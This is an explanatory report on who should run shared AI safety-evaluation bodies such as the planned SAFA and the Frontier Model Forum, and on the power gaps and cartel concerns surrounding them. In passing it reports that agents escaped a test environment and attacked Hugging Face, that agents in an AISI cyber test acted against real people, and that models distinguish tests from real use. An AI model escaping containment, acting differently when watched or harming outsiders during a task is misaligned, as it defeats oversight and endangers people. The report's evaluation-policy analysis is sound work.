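# Power Asymmetries and Trust in Shared AI Safety-Evaluation Bodies

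## Shared safety evaluation and the companies it covers

A shared evaluation body is an organisation that sets safety standards for several competing AI developers, tests their models, or approves the people who do the testing. American brokers have had a similar body for years, a private regulator that oversees the whole trade. In September 2026 three AI companies were exploring a shared body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

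A shared safety-evaluation body would cover a few frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, and might hold smaller developers to the same rules. The frontier developers have much more money, computing power and influence than either the smaller developers or the organisations that would do the testing. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should run such a body given this imbalance, and about whether the weaker parties would have good reason to trust it.

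### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards work. Cyberattacks are a convenient example because it is easy to tell whether the model got into the system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range has separate corporate, management and research zones, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines.

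AISI placed each model on an attacker's computer connected to the network but without login details. The model's only goal was to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research zone's administrator account. AISI gave no hints and, unlike in its earlier ranges, had planted no route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run that took about 15 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, but was slower and had a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

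AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) acknowledges that the results do not reflect the versions that the public uses, because AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. No human or AI team was defending the network. One important Windows protection was off because it clashed with the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. All of these conditions made the models look more capable. However, AISI thinks that better tooling, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The test therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that these models can break unaided into a small hardened network that nobody is watching. The NCSC warned against reading it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

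Disabling the safeguards was a choice about what to measure. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that government evaluators from ten countries and blocs agree that an evaluator should fix a test's purpose before running it. That purpose may be to estimate a model's best possible performance, as in Zero Energy, or its performance in expected use. A safeguard test measures how well a model resists misuse. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. Finding out what a model *will* do when left to itself is probably hardest, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

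### Standards, audits and certificates

The Zero Energy result does not by itself oblige OpenAI to do anything. An obligation needs a standard, and being confident that a company has met it requires some kind of check. The table adapts the vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to AI.

| Term | Meaning | In the cyberattack case |
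|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model can or will do, or of whether its safeguards work | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts |
| Standard | A document that states requirements | A rule might forbid the release of such a model until its safeguards stop a stated share of attacks |
| Audit | A check of a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information | An auditor would read test logs and interview staff to see whether the company had met the rule |
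| Certificate | A statement by an independent party, after a review and a decision, that the company has met the standard | The auditor would issue a dated statement, which carries no legal guarantee of its own |

Under ISO's definition, the requirements must be set before an audit begins, so whoever writes the standard has already determined much of the outcome. At present, that is often the developer. For example, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the evaluation and drew the conclusion when it assessed Astra's cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" capabilities, a category in its own Preparedness Framework that requires additional safeguards before release.

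Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company checked only against its own claims can claim very little. They want auditors to apply law and industry best practice as well.

ISO calls a developer's tests of its own product first-party work. OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, in which the model scored perfectly on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, are an example. A contractor that acts on the company's behalf and under its control is also doing first-party work. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested the model too. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether these tests count as independent depends on who controlled the work, not just on whether a separate company did it.

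Under ISO's definition, third-party work is done by an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. AISI's test of Astra comes close, although governments use AI too. A body jointly owned by the developers it tests fits ISO's categories poorly, because no single company controls it but it is not independent of its owners.

### The kinds of body

An industry forum is a group of companies that share safety research and publish common guidance, as several major developers do in the Frontier Model Forum. A non-profit evaluator, such as the American organisation METR, tests models or checks safety claims and has no owners who profit from the work. A government institute does the same work with public money. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body. A self-regulatory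 organisation is an industry-run or industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one without government supervision, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Evaluators can also pool their work. In July 2026, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests models, published a joint study of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

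### Five asymmetries of power

A power asymmetry is a lasting difference in what participants can pay for, know, refuse or decide. In shared evaluation it has five parts, and the same company does not always have the advantage in all of them.

Money and computing power come first because they buy some of the rest. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Evaluators work on a much smaller scale. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Running a test like this is cheap, but having one that is still hard enough to be useful is expensive. A smaller developer could easily pay for a $168 run, but would struggle to build the range or keep a team that could fix the problems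 the test revealed.

The gap in technical knowledge is widest between a developer and its evaluators. The developer knows how it trained the model and what went wrong, and it sees the results first. For example, OpenAI announced its worry about Astra before releasing the model. Industry insiders also doubt that CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine the newest systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), though insiders are hardly neutral on this.

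The gap between developers is smaller than their spending would suggest. Developers who cannot match the leaders' budgets usually work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Help Net Security quotes an AISI estimate that these models trail the frontier by four to six months. That lead still means the largest companies usually encounter a new danger first and have the first chance to decide how to test for it.

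Developers also have power over evaluators because they control access to the model. Most outside evaluators have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, meaning that they can send the model requests and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, and white-box access covers the parameters, the architecture and the training data. The developer of a closed model decides which kind an evaluator gets, usually in an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees. It can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Zero Energy depended on a version of Astra that lacks its cyber safeguards and that the public cannot obtain. The developer of an open-weight model has given up most of this power, since anyone can test the model without asking.

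Those who hold the votes and control the agenda decide the rules. ISO distinguishes a scheme's "members", who help to write, revise or approve its rules, from its "participants", who operate under the rules but have no part in making them. A smaller developer could easily end up as a participant in a scheme whose members are its largest competitors. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports a similar worry about SAFA, that makers of open models will find it hard to take part in setting standards that might later bind them. Control of the agenda matters even before anyone votes, because the people who define "frontier model" also choose whose models come up for testing.

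The last asymmetry is in companies' ability to leave. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, including CAISI's model-testing agreements and the White House Accord, which six US technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. If a frontier developer leaves a shared body, the body loses access to the models it most needs to evaluate. A smaller developer's departure has little effect on the body, and the developer may lose sales if customers and insurers come to expect a certificate.

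Meta has only some of these powers. It has a frontier developer's money and can stay outside any voluntary scheme without serious harm to itself, but it is not among the three companies designing SAFA.

### Trust and verification

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party. It rests on expecting that party to be competent, to be honest and to have some regard for one's interests, and any of these expectations can fail without the others. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. It could resume most of its work by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Publishing the incident is evidence of AISI's honesty, even though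 the incident itself counts against its competence. An evaluator could also be competent and honest but disregard others' interests, for example by choosing only tests that its biggest funders find easy to pass.

Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, which reduces the need to trust whoever made it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases its recommendations on "trust but verify", under which companies would publish more about their systems and outsiders would get the means to check that information.

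Checking cannot fully replace trust, however, because some claims are about the future. ISO uses "verification" for claims about past events and "validation" for claims about future use, which evidence can show only to be plausible. An auditor with the right logs could verify that Astra declined 91.5% of a set of attacks, but not that its safeguards will hold against attackers nobody has encountered yet.

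Verification also shifts some trust to the verifier. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest level an auditor could rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. For now, anyone who relies on an audit is trusting the auditor and, to a large extent, the audited company.

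Trust matters in four relationships:

- Between rivals. Each developer has to believe that the others are taking the tests honestly, and that secrets it gives to a shared body will not reach them.
- From smaller developers to the body. They may accept that its staff are able and truthful and still doubt that it will consider their interests when it writes the rules.
- Between developer and evaluator, in both directions. The developer hands over confidential information and sometimes an unguarded model. The evaluator relies on the developer to show it the real system and to let it publish bad news.
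- From the public to all of them. Outsiders can check very little of this themselves, and they bear much of the harm if the others are wrong.

### Four views on who should be in charge

Some argue that the leading developers should found and fund a common body themselves, since they have the expertise and governments have been slow. Critics reply that such a body would be a cartel in which the largest companies write rules that protect their own position. Others want governments to set the standards and require testing by law. Still others think each company should answer for its own products and hire its own auditor.

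## The case for a body founded and funded by the leading developers

Demis Hassabis made the fullest public case for an industry-funded body on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body. SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were designing by September, would have no federal oversight, and several of the arguments for Hassabis's plan are weaker when applied to SAFA.

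### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models. A model would go through it in five steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
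2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help where national security is involved, and outside auditors may assist.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
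5. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities.

The body would revise its tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and retire those that had become too easy. Developers would advise on the early tests. Later the body would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive. However, Hassabis does not want the companies that fund the body to control its board. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he describes a board with an independent majority that includes Turing Award winners. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the other seats. He hoped the body would be working before the end of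 the year.

Hassabis's model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He favoured this form because a technically focused body could keep up with the field and tighten its demands if the danger grew. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, adds political reasons. The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime for AI, but might accept a body at arm's length from government that started with voluntary tests and cost taxpayers nothing. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. FINRA has critics, including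 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accuses it of favouring the brokerages that fund it.

Hassabis's short essay does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or what would happen to a developer that failed them while they were still voluntary. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers, which would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

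Business leaders liked the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser and usually an opponent of tech regulation, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose reaction appears in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. They disagreed about who should have the final word. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Much of the praise came from people who run prospective member companies or who dislike direct regulation. It is good evidence that the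 leaders would join such a body, but weak evidence of how strict the body would be.

### Why the developers think they should lead

Supporters argue that only the leading developers have the people and computers to test frontier models properly, and that testing has to keep pace with releases. They also argue that a common rule would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones, and that government is too slow to provide such a rule.

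Critics concede much of the first claim. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector and that industry could fund and staff most of what is missing. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards agency, so both know what government lacks. But the word "only" in that claim is too strong, since a government institute, AISI, built Zero Energy. AISI could not itself produce a version of the model without cyber safeguards, and only that kind of access has to come from the developer.

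Nguyen and colleagues object mainly to developers going from funding a body to founding it. In their view, industry cannot supply "its own neutral convener". They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis would presumably point to the independent majority on his board. But FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, and there are still worries about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities.

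They would rather separate the work by who pays for it:

- Neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested".
- Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. One suggestion is to pair the security researchers at RAND with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

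Each developer would also promise money and model access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This arrangement seems to address the shortage of expertise better than an industry-run body would, because it uses the developers' money and staff without letting them write the standard. Its weak point is that Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral money.

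The claim about speed has good support. Hassabis was already calling for "fleet-footed" regulation in June 2026 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, says in Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Even Hassabis's proposed body might struggle at that pace, because a 30-day review could take as long as the gap between two models, and several generations might face the same tests if the tests are revised quarterly.

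A private body could probably rewrite its tests faster than an agency that has to go through formal rule-making, but it is less clear whether the tests would mean much. Nguyen and colleagues think there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models outgrow benchmarks, evaluators leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate for one version may not hold for the next. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at a single point in time, and would tell the public that early results are provisional. A government tester would face the same problems, which limit what any shared body can promise. Robinson sees the speed of releases as a reason for legislation instead, and regards self-policing as "no substitute for hard law".

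The third claim is the strongest. If one developer holds back a model for 30 days of testing and its rival does not, the rival gets a month of extra sales, but neither loses ground if both have to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks worse. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, but by September Amodei had concluded that this was not enough. In an open letter that Fortune (2026) covered in July, some AI company employees also ask for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

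A voluntary body will have trouble getting every company to take part. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reports. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, it is unclear why foreign developers would submit to an American body, beyond wanting to sell in the United States. Foreign developers matter because in July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests, but that there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones.

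A test also does little if nobody has to act on the result. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can find flaws, but that changing what companies do takes other tools, such as a duty to fix the flaws and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks.

Hassabis has two replies. First, he expects companies to want the prestige of the "frontier" label, but that is a weak incentive compared with a month of sales. Second, his plan has a mandatory stage, in which a developer that refused the tests would lose the American market. This is a good reply for commercial products, including foreign ones, although Kahn points out that the requirement would not reach a model built for another country's military. The mandatory stage also depends on the government, because an industry body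 could ask its members to wait but could not make anyone else do so.

Hassabis's own example partly contradicts the claim that government is slow. The government acted very fast but lacked a process that companies could plan around. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the affair "a bit of a wake-up call" in his interview with Axios.

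The troubles at CAISI are better evidence for his view. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because Burns had once worked for Anthropic.

The industry caused part of the delay, however. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but according to 李 the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives a slightly different account, in which the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Either way, it is awkward for the industry to cite government inaction as a reason to govern itself when two of its most powerful executives opposed the government's plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly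 answer that they had wanted federal oversight.

They can also answer that a private body need not be permanent. 李 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further. OpenAI still wants a stronger CAISI, as it explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, and by the end of November Amodei (2026) was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should have even this much of a role. He grants that the race is dangerous but observes that Amodei's company is currently winning it.

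### SAFA as planned

Hassabis's essay prompted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a body of their own, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. The talks were under way before Amodei's essay of 12 September, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, and OpenAI confirmed them three days after that essay. By 24 September the proposed body had a provisional name, SAFA, and a list of jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

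The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members wanted SAFA to add further tests. It was unclear how the two would divide the work and whether they would duplicate each other. Whether SAFA does its own testing affects the case for industry leadership, because the argument from computing power is mostly about testing. A body that only wrote standards and accredited auditors would need far less computing power and would be easier to fund without the developers' money.

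The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and other senior posts had mostly made their names outside the three companies:

| Candidate | Background |
|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | AI policy adviser in the Trump administration |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former US secretary of state |
| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
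| Beth Barnes (scientific adviser) | Founder and chief executive of METR |
| Paul Christiano (scientific adviser) | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation and adviser to CAISI |

李 cautions that the working group had not yet approached some candidates and that others may have dropped out of consideration. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job and had also contacted Prabhakar. With leaders from both parties, SAFA would be harder to dismiss as serving one administration. The scientific advisers would bring expertise, but also ties to the organisations involved. Barnes runs an evaluator that SAFA might have to accredit, and Christiano helps to govern the foundation of a company that SAFA would cover.

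Membership and the definition of a "frontier model", which SAFA would write itself, were undecided too. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most makers of open-weight models, though SAFA's standards might bind them later if their models became capable enough. Until then, the three founders would accept a burden that some of their rivals escaped, which is the problem a common rule is supposed to solve. SAFA's enforcement powers are also unknown. Without legal backing, it could presumably withhold its approval or expel a member, but those penalties work only if customers, insurers or governments care about them.

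As of early December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan. The Information, which broke the story, reported only that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI confirmed only that the companies were working on a standards body.

The White House Accord has firmer dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meta attended, along with SpaceX, Nvidia and SAFA's three founders, so the Accord covers more companies than SAFA's first round would. But the standards are internal, and nothing announced so far requires the companies to adopt the same ones.

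### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry non-profit. The Forum's *Membership* also lists Amazon and Meta. Its members fund it and supply much of its technical expertise. Three of the companies behind the Forum are now planning SAFA.

A company must meet three conditions to join the Forum. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record on safety, which means publicly acknowledging the risks, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and reviewing models throughout their lives. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years. The first condition excludes most smaller developers by design, however careful they are. That may be reasonable for a group that studies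 frontier risks, but it would be harder to defend in a body whose standards applied to outsiders.

The Forum's most concrete achievement is probably an agreement that its members signed in March 2025 to share information with one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards or a way to poison its training data.
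- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, and clues about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

This kind of sharing is useful even between companies that trust each other very little, because an attack that works on one model may well work on another. The Forum published a progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting and response in May. SAFA now plans to write rules on incident reporting and response too. The Forum's mandate is to create a channel between industry, civil society and government, but only the member firms signed the 2025 agreement.

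The membership conditions leave the important decisions with each company. A member must show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, but the company decides whether they do. A member must also support third-party evaluations in general, but it need not give a particular model to a particular evaluator. The conditions mention no penalty for a member that withholds information or releases a model against its own guidelines.

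SAFA's planners want a body with more power to act than the Forum. But one person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, according to 李. Meta's membership shows how little the Forum requires of its members, since the company belongs to it while its chief executive rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

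## The case that such a body would protect the companies that run it

The Frontier Model Forum has little power over companies outside it, but a body like SAFA could have much more. If customers and governments came to rely on its standards, three of the largest developers would have written the conditions on which their competitors can sell. Critics call this a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to restrict a market instead of competing. They also call it regulatory capture, in which companies take over the body that should restrain them and use it for their own benefit.

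### Aidan Gomez's essay

Aidan Gomez is the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that on 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or to grant "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some of them. Gomez replied the next day with Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which calls the request "a cartel by any other name".

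Gomez writes that AI needs guardrails and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. His objection is about who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules protect. In his view, a few dominant companies are using fear to gain the power both to set safety standards for the whole world and to decide how fast the technology advances.

He offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three credit-rating agencies without publishing the criteria for others to qualify, and the agencies later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and so important to safety that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

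In both cases a public authority gave the private gatekeepers their power. This supports Gomez's fear of an antitrust waiver, which would also be a public grant, but it gives less support to his alternative. Two days after the essay, he told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate globally (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). But a government agency created the barrier to competing with the rating agencies. Government control would have the important benefit of letting smaller developers appeal to someone other than their competitors, but it would not guarantee that newcomers could qualify.

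Like Gomez, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

### David Sacks on fixed costs

David Sacks distrusts government testing as much as industry standards. In July he preferred Hassabis's plan to direct federal regulation, but by August he was calling the plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said the "self" in self-regulation was a fig leaf for a new government agency, and that waiting for its approval would slow American companies down horribly.

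In a September post, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, saying that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he also objects to sending evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

His most specific objection is about cost. Anthropic had written a draft bill that was circulating in Congress by October. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the calculations done in training) as a frontier system. Sacks conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), but he expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

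Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, after Amodei again appealed for federal legislation. The leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, about 100 times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵, so developers of much weaker systems would have to pay for safeguards meant for the strongest ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his argument that richer companies could absorb the expense more easily.

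Sacks was attacking a bill, but his point about cost applies equally to a private body if its tests and audits cost small and large developers about the same. His complaint about queues applies less well to SAFA, which would have no legal power to delay a release.

### Sincere concern and commercial interest

The objection can hold even if the companies sincerely believe what they say about safety. Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because they are spending huge sums, want to sell shares to the public, and have no large "moats", meaning lasting advantages that keep competitors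 out. He concludes that governments should not let them form "a safety cartel" and points to the legal duties in the European Union's AI Act as a better approach.

Executives in this position could favor rules that suit them without inventing a danger. They would only have to find the arguments for those rules slightly more convincing than the arguments for others, which is an easy mistake to make honestly.

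Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for slower development suspicious, because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting the American companies on price. Like von Thun, she thinks the companies have both motives. However, the timing has another explanation. In July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists this incident as one of Amodei's two main reasons for acting when he did.

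### Raising rivals' costs

A company might sometimes welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more, because their customers may then switch to it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose a leading company has 70 customers and a smaller rival has 30, and each customer brings in $1 million a year after running costs. The rival spends $25 million a year on staff and research, so it makes a $5 million profit. Now each company needs a safety certificate that costs $10 million a year. That is about $143,000 per customer for the leader and $333,000 for the rival, which now loses $5 million a year and closes. If 15 of its customers move to the leader, they bring in $15 million, which covers the leader's certificate and leaves it $5 million a year better off than before, but if only five move, the leader is $5 million worse off.

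The strategy therefore benefits the leader only if the rival cannot avoid the cost, the cost is large enough to weaken the rival, and enough of the rival's customers switch to the leader. Those customers might instead choose another competitor or run an open-weight model themselves.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. Anthropic would admit them voluntarily but wants governments to make its competitors do the same, and only that requirement could turn a burden into an advantage. Il Foglio also borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to two groups that support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because it closes the legal shops. Il Foglio says Anthropic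 is both the preacher and the bootlegger.

Embedded evaluators are a weak example, though. Amodei wanted the requirement to cover American frontier companies, and those competitors can easily afford an evaluator. Altman and Musk, who run two of those companies, backed his call for a slowdown on the day he made it. The theory fits better when a rule covers companies much smaller than the ones that proposed it.

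### The capture argument, premise by premise

The full argument against an industry body has five premises. Each could be checked once such a body was running.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The founders choose what counts as dangerous | They can set or block a threshold, and the list of dangers omits those typical of their own products |
| They choose tests that their own models can pass | Their models pass more often than outsiders' models that are equally safe by some other measure |
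| The cost weighs more on rivals | Testing takes a larger share of smaller developers' revenue, or delays their releases for longer |
| Buyers and governments come to require the certificate | Contracts, insurance policies or laws name it and accept no substitute |
| Entry falls | Fewer new developers appear than before, after allowing for the cost of computing |

SAFA's plans give some support to the premise about danger, since SAFA would write its own definition of a frontier model. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it. How SAFA's founders would vote is still unknown, but the list of dangers SAFA would test for would be more revealing. Outsiders can tamper with an open-weight model, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.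 If SAFA tested thoroughly for tampering but ignored what developers do with unreleased models, critics would have good reason to be suspicious.

It would be harder to show that the founders had chosen tests that suited their own models. A rule that models must decline 90% of attempts to trick them into forbidden cyber work would admit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and block any competitor's model that performed like the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That threshold might be self-serving, or it might be the right level. Researchers could not tell which from pass rates alone, because the founders' models might really be safer. They would need a separate measure, such as how often criminals misused each model after release. Hassabis's held-out tests would stop developers from training their models on the answers, but the founders could still influence which abilities the tests covered.

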